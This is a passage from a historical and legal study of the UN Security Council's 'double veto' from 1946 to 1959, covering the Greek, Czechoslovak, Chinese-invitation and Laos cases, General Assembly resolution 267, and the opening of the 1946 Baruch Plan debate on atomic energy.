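Johnson was right that the text of his draft took no side in the dispute. But he had also said he hoped the Assembly would find a solution where the Council had failed, and the draft would have moved the case from the Council, where the Soviet Union could veto a recommendation, to the Assembly, where it could not. That gave Moscow a good reason to oppose the draft, but it does not show that the draft was substantive. If a matter became substantive whenever a permanent member disliked its consequences, the category of procedural matters would have no fixed content. Lange's definition of procedure as the Council's own internal business is easier to apply because it does not require predicting consequences, though his other criterion, importance, does. Johnson also had less support in the Charter than Canada's supporters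 had in 1946, because Article 12 does not appear under the heading "Procedure".

### Which vote comes first

Gromyko was also the Council's president that month. When the debate on the merits ended, he announced that the Council would vote under Article 27(3), which would allow a veto of the American draft. Johnson challenged this as a ruling. Gromyko replied that he had only given an opinion. He said a president could rule on points of order, but the Council had to decide whether a proposal was procedural. Hodgson recalled that Gromyko had said "I rule" earlier in the afternoon, and complained that members could no longer tell whether he had ruled.

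The distinction mattered because a ruling stood unless members voted to overturn it, whereas a Council decision on the category took a separate vote, which the Soviet Union could veto under Part II.

Members then spent much of the rest of the debate arguing about the order of the votes. Johnson wanted to vote on the draft at once. The president would announce whether it had passed, and if he declared it defeated because it was substantive, the Council could argue about that afterwards. Johnson said this had been the practice, and the Belgian delegate, Joseph Nisot, moved that the Council follow it. In fact, practice had been mixed. The Council had voted on the Spanish draft before voting on whether it was procedural or substantive, but for the membership applications it had voted on that question first.

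Faris El-Khouri of Syria said the American plan was unworkable, because if the draft received seven votes and a permanent member opposed it, nobody could announce whether it had passed until the Council had settled the other question. He proposed postponing all the votes to the next meeting so that members could study the matter, but only Syria, Poland and the Soviet Union voted for the delay. Gromyko insisted that the Council could not vote on a draft without knowing what kind of decision it was taking, and ruled accordingly. This time he had clearly made a ruling, and members challenged it. Two supported the ruling, eight voted against it and one abstained, so the Council would vote on the American draft first.

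This mattered to members because a government might vote differently if it knew what its vote would do. A permanent member that mildly disliked a proposal could vote against it under a majority rule and do little harm, but it might abstain if its "no" would defeat the proposal. An elected member that expected a veto could vote in favour without worrying about the results.

The order of the votes also affected who had to win the argument over the category. When the Council votes on the main proposal first, the president must announce the result. A president who thinks the matter is procedural can declare the proposal adopted over a permanent member's opposition, and the permanent member must then get that ruling reversed. The United Nations study shows that supporters of this order expected objections to come after the president's announcement and to fall under the rule on challenges to rulings.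 When the Council votes on the preliminary question first, supporters of the proposal have to win a vote on the category, which a permanent member can veto before the main vote begins.

The Americans did not have this advantage with Gromyko in the chair, because he was certain to declare their draft defeated. They may have wanted the count on the record anyway, as proof that most of the Council favoured sending the case to the Assembly. Nine members voted for the draft and two against. Gromyko declared that it had failed because a permanent member, his own government, had opposed it. Johnson challenged him, and Gromyko called a vote on the proposal that the matter was procedural. Eight members voted in favour, two against, and one abstained. He declared that this proposal had failed too, for the same reason, and that his ruling would stand until the Council overruled it. A United Nations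 table of the Council's meetings in 1947 lists both results as Soviet vetoes.

Nobody challenged the last ruling, although eight members had just said that the matter was procedural and eight had overruled Gromyko on the order of the votes. If the same eight had voted to overrule him again, the Council would have had to decide whether a permanent member can veto the overturning of a ruling. The United States had helped to write Part II of the Statement, which supported Gromyko's reading of the count, and that may explain why Johnson did not challenge the ruling.

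Before the meeting ended, the majority instead used the UN Security Council's *Resolution 34 (1947)* to remove the Greek question from the list of matters before the Council. Article 12 then no longer restrained the Assembly, because the Council had stopped dealing with the dispute. The resolution also provided for sending the documents to the Assembly. The majority lost two things Johnson had wanted to keep, the Council's own jurisdiction and the Subsidiary Group, which he said would have to end.

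The United Nations table records the vote on this resolution as nine to two, while the library entry for the resolution records nine to none with two abstentions. The difference matters because a vote without opposition would not show whether the decision was procedural or substantive. Nine to two is more likely, because the United Nations study lists the removal of the Greek question from the agenda among decisions that members accepted as procedural although a permanent member had voted against them, and Gromyko had said during the debate that he could not accept any proposal to remove it. He did not claim that he could veto the removal.

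### The Czechoslovak sub-committee

In February 1948 the Communist Party took power in Czechoslovakia, and Chile brought the matter to the Council as a case of Soviet interference. By May members had a draft resolution to appoint a sub-committee to receive or hear evidence, statements and testimony. Under its preamble, the appointment would not prejudge any later decision under Article 34, which gives the Council its power to investigate disputes.

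Both sides relied on Part I of the San Francisco Statement, which contains conflicting provisions. Supporters called the sub-committee a subsidiary organ under Article 29, and opponents called its hearing of witnesses an investigation. The Council had faced this problem in September 1946, when a permanent member's negative vote defeated a commission to investigate a Ukrainian complaint against Greece. Members discussed it again in February 1947, when they considered a sub-committee to examine evidence about an incident in the Corfu Channel. They did not vote in either case on whether the proposal was procedural or substantive.

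In May 1948 the French delegate, as president, held that "investigation" should have its widest meaning in this context. That is defensible, since the sponsors did want a veto on inquiries, and a committee that can only listen is still inquiring. But the drafters had tried to meet the sponsors' worry by stating in the preamble that the sub-committee would not commit the Council to anything. If the danger of an investigation lies in the steps it obliges the Council to take, the president should have given that statement more weight.

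The Council voted on 24 May. The president took the preliminary question first, explaining that if he waited and interpreted the main vote himself, his ruling might go against the majority. He asked whether the vote on the draft should "be considered a procedural vote". Eight members said yes, two said no, including one permanent member, and one abstained. The president ruled that under the San Francisco Statement the Council had decided to treat the draft as substantive, so his ruling went against the majority anyway.

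Four elected members, Argentina, Belgium, Canada and Colombia, challenged him and did not accept that Part II of the Statement was binding. In the Council's debates of these years, elected members argued that the Statement was not part of the Charter and that no organ of the San Francisco conference had endorsed it as an interpretation of Article 27. They said it might bind the governments that had issued it, but not the others. Some added that if the Statement was a treaty among the great powers, Article 103 of the Charter put their duties under the Charter above it. A permanent member argued that the Charter might never have come into force without the Statement, so it made no sense to set one against the other, and the Statement still bound the permanent members.

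### Rule 30 and the missing vote

The president treated the challenge as a point of order under rule 30 of the Council's rules of procedure. When a representative raises a point of order, the president must rule on it immediately. If someone challenges the ruling, the president submits it to the Council for immediate decision, "and it shall stand unless overruled". Reversing the ruling therefore takes seven votes, and an abstention helps the president as much as a vote in support.

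The president asked those who objected to his interpretation to raise their hands. The result was as follows.

| | Elected members | Permanent members | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| For overruling the president | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Against overruling him | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Abstaining | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Six members voted to overturn the ruling, one fewer than needed, so it stood even though only two voted to uphold it. The Council then voted nine to two in favour of the draft on the sub-committee, but it failed because one of the two opposing members was a permanent member.

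The president's ruling stood because three permanent members abstained. Eight members had voted shortly before to treat the draft as procedural, and at most five of them were elected members, so at least three were permanent members. Only one permanent member then voted to overrule the president. At least two of the three that abstained had therefore agreed with the majority about the sub-committee but did not vote to reverse the ruling against it. They presumably felt bound by Part II, which their governments had issued or joined. They also had an interest in upholding it, since a precedent that let seven members override a veto on classification could later be used against them.

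A seventh vote to overrule the president might not have settled the matter, because the permanent member that voted against overruling could have claimed that its vote was a veto. It could have argued that deciding whether a question is procedural is itself a substantive decision, however the Council makes it. The United Nations study concludes that the count does not show whether votes under rule 30 fall under Article 27(2) or 27(3), because the challenge lacked the votes to pass under either. A veto on overruling would preserve the president's ruling. This would help a permanent member that wanted to be able to veto the main proposal if the president had ruled the proposal substantive, and hurt it if the president had ruled the proposal procedural.

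### Who has to find seven votes

In June 1946, the Mexican president of the Council asked who supported his ruling that the draft resolution on Spain was procedural, and required seven votes and the agreement of all the permanent members. If he had instead asked who wanted to overrule him, as the president did in May 1948, only two members would have voted to do so, or three if the one that abstained had joined them. His ruling would have stood, and the resolution, which had nine votes, would have passed.

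The wording would also have changed the result in August 1946, when the Council's Polish president ruled that postponing the two applications was procedural. Four members disagreed, and even with both abstaining members they would have had only six votes, too few to overturn his ruling under the 1948 procedure.

The French president's ruling, however, could not have passed the test that the Mexican president set for himself, because it had only two supporters. It prevailed because the French president asked for objectors and because he had ruled in favour of the veto.

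In all four cases the members who wanted a majority decision, not their opponents, had to find seven votes. Part II of the Statement required this when the Council voted directly on whether a proposal was procedural. It did not mention presidential rulings, and members disagreed on whether rule 30 applied to rulings on this question. Some permanent members argued, as Gromyko did in 1947, that whether a proposal is procedural is not a point of order, that no president could rule on it, and that using rule 30 might contradict the Statement. Others answered that a president has to use his own judgement to interpret the result of a vote, and that rule 30 makes no exception for any kind of challenge.

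The French president applied rule 30 in favour of the veto, but a president with the opposite view could apply it against the veto, as the British president did in 1950. The presidency rotates monthly among the members, so a permanent member that benefited from rule 30 in May could lose a ruling under it in June.

### What the blocked proposals had in common

One of the four disputed proposals would have created a body to collect facts, like the commission on Greece that a permanent member had vetoed in September 1946. The other three involved the General Assembly. Under Article 12, keeping Spain on the Council's list affected what the Assembly could recommend. The Council considers membership applications and makes recommendations to the Assembly, which admits new members. The American draft on Greece was addressed directly to the Assembly.

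Over the same years the Council adopted agendas and issued invitations against a permanent member's vote. These decisions determine what the Council discusses and who attends. A fact-finding body or a referral to the Assembly, by contrast, lets work on a case continue after the permanent members disagree, and produces findings or recommendations that a permanent member may be unable to stop. This difference explains the Soviet Union's resistance better than either of Lange's tests does.

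It does not explain where the Council drew the line. Removing the Greek question from the list freed the Assembly to act, as the American request would have done. Yet in the same meeting, members accepted the removal as procedural and defeated the request as substantive. The Spanish case makes the line look even stranger, because a majority could take a question off the list but could not pass a resolution to keep one on it. A majority that feared a double veto could therefore look for a step that the Council already treated as procedural and that had much the same effect.

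## 1947 to 1959: attempts to limit the double veto

Such a substitute step was not always available, and opponents of the double veto wanted a more general remedy. In the General Assembly, they drew up a list of decisions that the Council should treat as procedural. In the Council, two presidents went further, and each declared a proposal procedural even though a permanent member had voted against treating it as procedural.

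### Ninety-eight possible decisions

On 21 November 1947, two months after the double veto on Greece, the Assembly asked its new Interim Committee to study voting in the Council. The committee was open to all UN members and worked between the Assembly's annual sessions, but the Soviet Union and its allies boycotted it. The Assembly also wanted the committee to consult the Council, but no consultation took place.

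The United Nations' *Reports of the Interim Committee of the General Assembly* (1948) describe the committee's method. The UN Secretariat listed the decisions the Council might take under the Charter or the Statute of the International Court of Justice, and a sub-committee of seventeen states amended the list to 98 entries. Members asked whether each decision was procedural under Article 27(2). Where they could not agree, they asked whether the Council would work better if any seven members could take the decision, whatever its legal category.

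The committee classified a decision as procedural if it met any of five tests:

- It applied a provision that the Charter places under the heading "Procedure".
- It concerned the Council's relations with other UN organs, or a request for their help.
- It concerned the Council's internal working and the conduct of its business.
- It closely resembled a decision that passed one of the other tests.
- The Council needed it to reach or carry out a procedural decision.

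The Council can use a procedural vote to invite a state outside the UN to join a discussion, but it must also set conditions for that state and decide whether the state has accepted them. Without the last test, a permanent member could undermine the majority's power to issue the invitation by vetoing either of these steps.

The test about other UN organs was the most open to dispute. Under it, the American draft on Greece in 1947 was procedural, as the Americans had argued, because it asked the Assembly for recommendations. But the Council also makes recommendations to the Assembly on admitting members, expelling them and appointing a Secretary-General. These decisions concern relations between organs just as much, yet the committee classified none of them as procedural. The committee had evidently considered their importance too, as Lange had in 1947.

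The committee sorted the 98 decisions as follows.

| Committee's conclusion | Decisions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | 36 | Adopting the agenda, inviting states to take part, asking the Assembly for recommendations, creating subsidiary organs |
| Any seven votes should be enough, whatever the category | 21 | Admitting members, investigating a dispute, recommending terms of settlement, deciding whether a matter is procedural |
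| No recommendation | 29 | Finding a threat to peace, imposing sanctions, using force, expelling a member, choosing a Secretary-General |
| Depends on the particular step | 7 | Instructing the Military Staff Committee, checking compliance with provisional measures |
| Charter or Court Statute already sets the vote | 5 | Electing judges of the International Court |

The committee listed postponing a membership application and asking the Assembly for recommendations as procedural, although the Council had treated both as substantive between 1946 and 1948. The British delegate said the Greek case was not a precedent, because a double veto might frustrate the Council at the time but could not change the nature of a question. The committee also listed removing an item from the Council's agenda, but not keeping one there, which had been the issue over Spain.

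The committee was more cautious about fact-finding. It considered the creation of a subsidiary organ procedural, but the veto would still apply to the organ's terms of reference if they let it take steps that a permanent member could have vetoed in the Council. Belgium thought those terms should determine whether the whole decision was procedural. The committee did not classify investigation as procedural, and only recommended that seven votes should be enough for it. On checking whether states were obeying a ceasefire, it said that requesting information would be procedural but sending a commission to investigate on the spot would not. So even with the Soviet Union absent, the committee did not claim that the Charter already allowed a majority to order an inquiry.

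### Who decides what is on the list

A permanent member could defeat the purpose of such a list by denying that a proposal fell under it. The United States therefore asked the committee to recommend that any seven members could decide whether a matter belonged to one of the listed categories. Its delegate warned that the list would otherwise lose most of its value, and the delegates of Argentina, China and Turkey agreed. Norway objected that the permanent members had not accepted the list, so a decision by seven members that it covered a proposal would have no legal significance, and a permanent member could still insist on unanimity.

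The committee also recommended that any seven members should be able to decide the preliminary question. The American delegate said that the Soviet Union had abused Part II of the San Francisco Statement by applying it to matters that the Charter clearly made procedural. He said the sponsors had meant Part II only for kinds of decision that nobody had yet classified.

Argentina argued from Article 18 of the Charter, which covers voting in the General Assembly, that the Council's ordinary majority should decide which of its two voting rules applies. Under Article 18, important questions need a two-thirds majority, but a simple majority can decide which further categories of question count as important. The analogy shows that such a rule can work, but it also supports the opposing view, since the drafters of the Charter wrote the rule into Article 18 and left it out of Article 27, which covers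 voting in the Council.

France and the United Kingdom dissociated themselves from the recommendation and maintained that deciding the preliminary question required the permanent members' unanimity, as the Statement provided. Belgium and Norway proposed asking the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion whenever members disagreed about whether a question was procedural, and the British supported this. But the Council would first have to decide to ask the Court, and a permanent member might claim a veto over that decision too. The committee tried to prevent this by listing requests for an advisory opinion as procedural.

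A majority of the committee thought that members could apply the procedural list even if they considered the Statement binding. They argued that Part II required unanimity only for matters that neither the Charter nor Part I had classified. The committee wanted members to follow the list when voting on a proposal's category, when interpreting such a vote as president, and when voting on a challenge to a president's ruling. The list classed overruling a president on a point of order as procedural, so a permanent member could not veto it. The committee had therefore described how a president might defeat a double veto, and a president did so two years later.

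### Resolution 267 and the Soviet refusal

In late 1948 China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States turned the committee's conclusions into a draft resolution. The United Nations' *Twenty-Fourth Meeting* (1948), the record of an Assembly committee's debate on 2 December, shows what the Soviet Union's allies feared. The Yugoslav delegate, Aleš Bebler, pointed out that a simple majority could create subsidiary bodies, choose their members and define their tasks. He expected it to send commissions to all the "countries of popular democracy", meaning the communist states of Eastern Europe.

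The French delegate, Ordonneau, replied that the reservation about terms of reference preserved the veto over the only really important part. He also saw no danger in letting a majority refer a case to the Assembly. The Council could already remove an item from its agenda by a procedural vote, after which any UN member could take the matter to the Assembly. The majority had used much the same route for Greece in 1947. Ordonneau's argument is good but incomplete, because a referral, unlike removal from the agenda, would let the Council keep jurisdiction, which was why the Americans had preferred it.

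Bebler also accused the majority of choosing voting rules to suit itself. His example was a text on Trust Territories, which UN members administered under international supervision. An Assembly committee had adopted the text by a simple majority. One paragraph forbade political unions between those territories and the states administering them, and the United States failed to get it and another paragraph removed in committee. In the full Assembly, the United States argued that the two paragraphs were important enough to need a two-thirds majority, and they were not adopted. The United States had classified a question to get the voting rule it wanted, a practice it condemned in the Council, though this did not show that the Soviet double vetoes were justified.

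The Western powers supported a limit on the veto only if each of them could refuse it. Australia wanted to go further and proposed an amendment asking the permanent members to give up the veto on everything except enforcement. Ordonneau said France could not vote for the resolution if it contained this amendment. The American delegate, Benjamin Cohen, also opposed it, because the four-power draft depended on agreement among the permanent members and the Australian text did not include that condition.

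The Assembly ran out of time in Paris and returned to the draft in New York in April 1949, ten days after twelve Western states signed the North Atlantic Treaty. According to the United Nations' *Hundred and Ninety-Fourth Plenary Meeting* (1949), Soviet and Czechoslovak delegates raised the treaty in the debate, and the British delegate Hector McNeil warned that the Soviet Union could nullify all the Assembly's work by refusing the recommendation. On 14 April the Assembly adopted resolution 267 (III) by 43 votes to 6, with two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *The problem of voting in the Security Council* (1949).

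The text, which Secretary-General Trygve Lie sent to the Council (Lie (1949), in *Letter dated 25 April 1949 from the Secretary-General to the President*), has four recommendations:

1. All Council members should treat the 35 decisions in an annex as procedural.
2. The permanent members should seek agreement on when they might refrain from using the veto, and should give favourable consideration to the committee's 21 other decisions.
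3. They should consult one another before important votes, use the veto only on questions they considered vital, and explain why.
4. UN members who gave the Council new functions by treaty should exclude the veto "to the greatest extent feasible".

The annex covers much routine business, such as the Council's periodic meetings, its records and the publication of documents in other languages. It also includes reminding states of their obligations under the Charter and asking the Secretary-General to call a special session of the Assembly. Of the committee's 36 procedural decisions, the annex omits only the request to the International Court for an advisory opinion. A permanent member could therefore still argue that it could veto the referral to the Court that Belgium and Norway had proposed as a solution, though the Assembly could request an opinion itself.

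The preliminary question was among the 21 decisions covered by the second recommendation, not the 35 in the annex. The Assembly therefore asked the permanent members to agree to give up their veto on classification, but it did not declare that they had no such veto.

None of this bound the Council, because the Assembly acted under Article 10 of the Charter, which lets it discuss the powers of other UN organs and make recommendations to them. The Assembly could explain how most governments read Article 27 but could not impose that reading, and any amendment of the article needed ratification by all five permanent members. Ordonneau had cited the Assembly's limited power to reassure the draft's opponents, saying that the Council remained in charge of its own procedure.

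The permanent members met in October 1949 to discuss the resolution. According to the United Nations study of early voting practice, the American president of the Council reported that they could not agree because the Soviet Union had not changed its position on the second recommendation. The other four had not changed their positions either, and all five accepted only the principle of consulting one another before important decisions. *The So-Called Double Veto* (Rudzinski, 1951) gives an example of how little the annex affected the Soviet position. In October 1950 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Vyshinsky, still maintained that a permanent member could veto a Council decision to call a special session of the Assembly. By then a president of the Council had already used the other remedy.

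### The invitation to the People's Republic of China

In 1949 the communists won the Chinese civil war and founded the People's Republic of China. The defeated government of the Republic of China retreated to Taiwan but kept China's seat on the Council. In September 1950 the Council was considering a complaint that the United States had carried out an armed invasion of Taiwan. Ecuador proposed inviting a representative of the People's Republic to the meetings on this complaint.

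The Statement included invitations among its examples of procedural decisions. Opponents of the draft answered that the Statement referred to states outside the Council, whereas China was already a member. Supporters of the draft relied on precedent, on resolution 267, and on rule 39 of the Council's rules of procedure, which lets it invite people to supply information. They added that the Council adopts its rules under Article 30, which appears under the heading "Procedure". Both sides knew that the invitation bore on the larger question of which government represented China. But rule 39 allowed the Council to hear a representative of the People's Republic without deciding who should hold the seat, so the procedural argument is the stronger one.

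The Council held three votes on 29 September, with Gladwyn Jebb of the United Kingdom as president.

| Question | For | Against | Abstaining | Result declared by the president |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt Ecuador's draft | 7 | 3 | 1 | Adopted |
| Treat the draft as procedural | 9 | 1 | 1 | Adopted |
| Overrule the president | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ruling stands |

Two permanent members, the Republic of China and the United States, voted against the draft in the morning. It received exactly the seven votes it needed, and Jebb declared it adopted. In the afternoon he asked whether the draft was procedural, and only the Republic of China voted no. The United States, which had opposed the invitation, did not oppose a classification that let it pass.

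The Republic of China's delegate objected that his negative vote had defeated the proposal to treat the draft as procedural. He was right by the practice of 1946 to 1948, but Jebb ruled that the morning's vote had been procedural. The delegate said that Jebb had exceeded his powers, and offered to submit the ruling to the International Court for an advisory opinion. Jebb treated this as a formal challenge under rule 30, by which a president's ruling stands unless the Council overrules it, and asked for a vote. Nobody voted for or against, and nobody abstained, so Jebb concluded that his ruling stood. The Chinese delegate asked for the record to show that he considered Jebb's action arbitrary and his decisions illegal and invalid.

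The Republic of China's representative may have refused to vote because voting would have implied that rule 30 applied. His vote would not have changed the result, since overruling Jebb required the support of seven members and a veto can only block a decision.

Rudzinski, a former legal adviser to the Polish delegation, had anticipated this. In the first version of his article, submitted in January 1950, he stressed the hidden possibilities of the procedure that the Council had followed over Czechoslovakia. Jebb used Rule 30, which had protected a ruling in favour of the veto in that case, to protect a ruling against one.

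The Republic of China had helped to weaken the double veto. In 1948 its delegate agreed with the Americans that no permanent member should be able to decide alone whether a matter was on the list of recommended categories, and it co-sponsored the draft of resolution 267. The Soviet Union, the main user of the double veto, did not want to defend it on this occasion. It supported the invitation, and it had stayed away from the Council from January to August 1950 because it did not accept the Republic of China's delegate as China's lawful representative. The case shows what happened to an isolated permanent member whose right to its seat was already in dispute, so it is weaker evidence of what the Council could do to the Soviet Union.

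### The Laos sub-committee

The Council overrode the Soviet Union in the same way in September 1959, after Laos accused North Vietnam of aggression and asked for UN help. The Council met on 7 September to consider a report by the Secretary-General, Dag Hammarskjöld, on the letter from Laos. According to the United Nations record, the Soviet delegate, Arkady Sobolev, objected at the start of the meeting that the Council was in "a rather strange position", because nobody had put the situation in Laos before it. The Council could still adopt the agenda by a procedural vote, and it did.

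France, the United Kingdom and the United States then proposed a sub-committee of Argentina, Italy, Japan and Tunisia to examine the statements made in the Council, receive further statements and documents, make any inquiries it thought necessary, and report back. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, the Council voted ten to one that the proposal was procedural, and the president supported this finding. The Council then adopted the proposal, also by ten to one. The Soviet Union cast the negative vote both times.

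The president, Italy's delegate, reasoned that the draft was procedural because it created a subsidiary organ under Article 29, which falls under the heading "Procedure". Supporters could also cite the Council's rule 28, which lets it appoint a committee for a specified question, and Part I of the Statement, where the sponsors listed the creation of such bodies as procedural. After the meeting, Soviet diplomats protested to Hammarskjöld that presenting the sub-committee as a procedural measure was wrong in substance and in form. They also complained that the Council had ignored the 1954 Geneva agreements, which had ended the French war in Indochina.

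The Soviet Union had a better legal case than the Republic of China had in 1950. In May 1948 the Council had treated a proposal for a sub-committee on Czechoslovakia as substantive, although the sub-committee would only have received or heard evidence. The Laos sub-committee could also make inquiries. Paragraph 5 of Part I of the Statement had listed calling for reports and hearing witnesses as ways to conduct an investigation, which a permanent member could veto. France was now a sponsor of the Laos draft, although its delegate had argued in 1948 for the widest meaning of "investigation".

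Resolution 267 did not clearly help the majority either. It listed the creation of subsidiary organs as procedural, but kept the veto over an organ's terms of reference if they authorized steps that would be subject to veto in the Council itself. Investigation was subject to veto unless the permanent members agreed otherwise, and in October 1949 they had failed to agree.

The best defence of the ruling is that the sub-committee had a more modest purpose than an investigation under Article 34 of the Charter. The Council investigates under that article to determine whether a dispute is likely to endanger peace, while the sub-committee was to gather information and leave any such finding to the Council. Hammarskjöld took this limit seriously and thought that the members' visits within Laos should have a clearly defined purpose and supplement the information they had collected from the government.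 A majority that defends an inquiry as procedural may therefore have to accept a narrower one.

### Whom the San Francisco Statement binds

Whether Jebb and his Italian successor acted lawfully depends partly on the legal force of the Statement. Some Council members treated it as decisive for the whole Council, some thought it bound only the five governments that had issued or joined it, and some denied that it was a binding agreement at all.

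The permanent member that thought the Charter might have failed without the Statement made the strongest case for it. It added that no president could change the permanent members' obligations by how he interpreted a vote, and that the Council could not call a proposal procedural if one of them objected. This would have bound elected members in practice, because they could not get a proposal put to a procedural vote over such an objection. Their governments had known of the Statement when they signed the Charter, but had not accepted it as an agreed interpretation.

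If the Statement bound only its signatories, the two presidents were in different positions. Italy had not joined the Statement and did not enter the UN until 1955, so its delegate was free to follow his own reading of the Charter. Jebb represented Britain, one of the sponsors, so he could defend his ruling only if Part II did not cover the invitation or the British promise no longer held.

This view also raises a voting problem, because until 1965 the Council had only six elected members, who could not overrule a president without the vote of at least one signatory. An attempt in 1948 failed, with only one signatory voting for it. But when a president ruled against the veto, the other signatories could leave the ruling in place by doing nothing, as they did in 1950, so they did not have to vote for anything that contradicted the Statement.

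In the Assembly debate of December 1948, Cohen argued that the Statement was a declaration, not a contract, and that the great powers had not made it part of the Charter. If they could properly explain their attitude in 1945, he said, they could do so again in the light of experience. Some permanent members later told the Council that it was a statement of general attitude, not an agreement binding for ever. This description is plausible, since no government ratified the Statement. But one government cannot announce a new common attitude on behalf of five, and the Soviet Union had not changed its own. The United States had also persuaded the smaller states to accept Article 27 partly by telling them that US membership depended on the voting formula, so its later dismissal of the accompanying explanation is less convincing.

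The elected members argued that the Charter prevails over the Statement under Article 103, but that article applies only where the two conflict. Article 27 does not say who decides whether a matter is procedural, so a permanent member can follow Part II of the Statement in doubtful cases without breaking any Charter rule. A conflict arises only if the member uses Part II to veto something that the Charter clearly assigns to a procedural vote, so Article 103 can limit the double veto but not abolish it.

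Reading Part I together with Part II leads to the same limit. Some elected members insisted that anyone who invoked the Statement had to accept all of it. Some permanent members maintained that if the Charter and Part I both clearly showed a proposal to be procedural, nobody could use Part II to make it substantive. The sponsors' wording supports this reading, since Part II begins with the claim that the Charter already indicates most of the answers. The British could therefore consistently hold in 1948 that the preliminary question needed unanimity and rule in 1950 that the Republic of China's vote had not blocked the invitation. This reading is less useful for Laos, because the two passages of the Statement that apply to a fact-finding body contradict each other.

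Rudzinski described the dispute as a choice between limited and unlimited use of the preliminary question. Under limited use, a permanent member may raise it only when there is reasonable doubt about a proposal's category. Under unlimited use, it may do so whenever it likes. Sievers and Daws (2015), in *Is the process for recommending an SG a "procedural" or a "substantive" ...*, observe that the Council has never required a permanent member to give convincing grounds for calling a draft substantive, which favours the unlimited reading. If use is limited, somebody has to judge whether the doubt is reasonable, and in 1950 the president did so. The limited reading therefore moves much of the power to decide the category from the objecting member to the president and to the members who could overrule him.

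### Did the double veto survive?

The 1950 and 1959 cases can be read as ending the double veto. Twice in a row a permanent member voted against treating a proposal as procedural, and the Council adopted the proposal anyway. Both decisions were carried out. A representative of the People's Republic of China spoke in the Council in November 1950, and the sub-committee went to Laos. Each of the five permanent members also went along with at least one of the rulings. The Soviet Union let Jebb's ruling stand, and the Republic of China, which had made a similar objection in 1950, voted with the majority that overrode the Soviet objection in 1959.

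This evidence of acceptance is weaker than it looks, because each permanent member accepted the result when it wanted the proposal or could tolerate it. The two that lost protested that the decision was unlawful. The Council's practice on abstentions also departed from what the Charter seems to require, but it rested on dozens of decisions, and the United Nations study records that every permanent member affirmed it. Two disputed rulings nine years apart cannot establish a new rule in the same way.

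The other reading is that the two cases show only what a willing president can do with enough support. The disputes of 1946 to 1948 had already depended on which side the president left needing seven votes. Because the presidency changes every month, the outcome may depend on who holds it when a dispute arises.

If the president is unwilling, much depends on whether a permanent member can veto a motion to overrule the president's ruling. If it cannot, any seven members can defeat a double veto, whoever presides. Rudzinski thought that the Council had settled this question in the Czechoslovak case. He concluded that the vote there was procedural from a note in the printed record of the meeting, which explains that the motion to reject the president's ruling failed because it lacked seven votes. But the United Nations study is right that the count alone does not show whether the vote was procedural.

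Other sources give Rudzinski's view better support. The Assembly's 35 procedural decisions included overruling a president on a point of order. Sievers and Daws also list "Rulings of the President" among ten matters that the Council had come to accept as procedural, a list taken from the UN's records of Council practice for 1946 to 1951 and 1956 to 1958. A permanent member could still argue that whether a proposal is procedural is not a point of order. Against this, Rudzinski cites a 1949 definition by an Assembly committee, under which a point of order may concern how a chairman uses the powers that the rules give him. Those powers include announcing whether a proposal has passed. However, the committee was writing about the Assembly, not the Council.

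If a Soviet delegate had been president on 7 September 1959, he would probably have declared the Laos draft defeated. The other ten members could have overruled him with three votes to spare, if overruling him was procedural and they all voted for it. They might not all have done so, since three permanent members had abstained in the same kind of vote in 1948.

Sievers and Daws concluded in 2015 that the Laos case had created "a window of uncertainty" about whether the double veto was still valid. In 2020, they described the permanent members' veto on the preliminary question, whether a matter is procedural, as firmly established. The two statements are compatible if the first is about what would happen in a real dispute and the second is about the rule the Council inherited. Sievers and Daws also say that a president cannot settle a challenge on the preliminary question by a ruling and must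 put it to a vote. The presidents of 1950 and 1959 held that vote but did not treat a permanent member's "no" as a veto when they announced the result.

On balance, the second reading is more convincing. The Council never rejected Part II of the Statement or replaced it with another rule, and the 1950 ruling is consistent with a double veto limited to doubtful cases. The Laos ruling is harder to reconcile with any version of Part II, because it was doubtful whether creating the sub-committee was a procedural matter, and the permanent member still lost. Because the Council later avoided votes on the preliminary question, no president has had to choose between following the Laos ruling and returning to the practice of 1948.

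The list of ten accepted matters suggests where the majority had made lasting gains by the late 1950s. It includes calling an emergency special session of the Assembly, which Vyshinsky had said was subject to veto. It does not include creating fact-finding bodies or asking the Assembly for recommendations on a dispute, which had caused two of the Soviet double vetoes. The Assembly's own 1949 list had included such requests and, with a reservation, subsidiary organs, but neither had become settled practice.

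## 1944 to 1997: how other treaty bodies separate kinds of decision

The Security Council argued for thirteen years about who decides whether a question is procedural, because Article 27 has no rule for classifying questions. In those years and later, governments that founded other organisations often wrote such a rule into the treaty, or gave no single state enough power for the classification to matter so much. The first attempt to remove the veto from one subject by treaty began in June 1946, twelve days before the first double veto.

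### Baruch's demand and the Soviet answer

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for atomic energy to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, and license and inspect the rest. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

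Baruch made it a condition that no country could veto punishment for violations, because a permanent member could otherwise build bombs in breach of the treaty and then block its own punishment. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said. He limited the demand to atomic energy and defended it mainly by arguing that the response to a violation had to be fast. After the Authority had built plants in several countries, a government that seized one might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

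Baruch also wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for five offences, including possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants and running a dangerous project without a licence. If a treaty fixes the penalty, the only question left is whether a state has committed the offence. A veto over that finding would protect an offender as effectively as a veto over the penalty, so Baruch's condition had to cover both.

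The plan had its own classification problem, since states needed to know which projects were dangerous. Baruch admitted the line between dangerous and non-dangerous projects was "not hard and fast" and wanted the Authority to re-examine it constantly. He thought only the best-informed agency in the field could draw it, and partly for that reason gave the Authority a monopoly on research into atomic explosives. But he did not specify what majority could move the line, although moving it could turn a lawful national project into an international crime.

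The Soviet Union answered within days. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported Gromyko's proposal for an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. Gromyko refused to give up the veto, but in December Molotov told the General Assembly that the unanimity rule did not apply to the work of control commissions once the Council had set them up, so no government could use its veto to obstruct an inspection. In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed an international control commission, within the framework of the Security Council, that would inspect atomic plants and recommend to the Council measures against violators. The commission could make its own decisions by majority, but the permanent members would keep their veto over sanctions.

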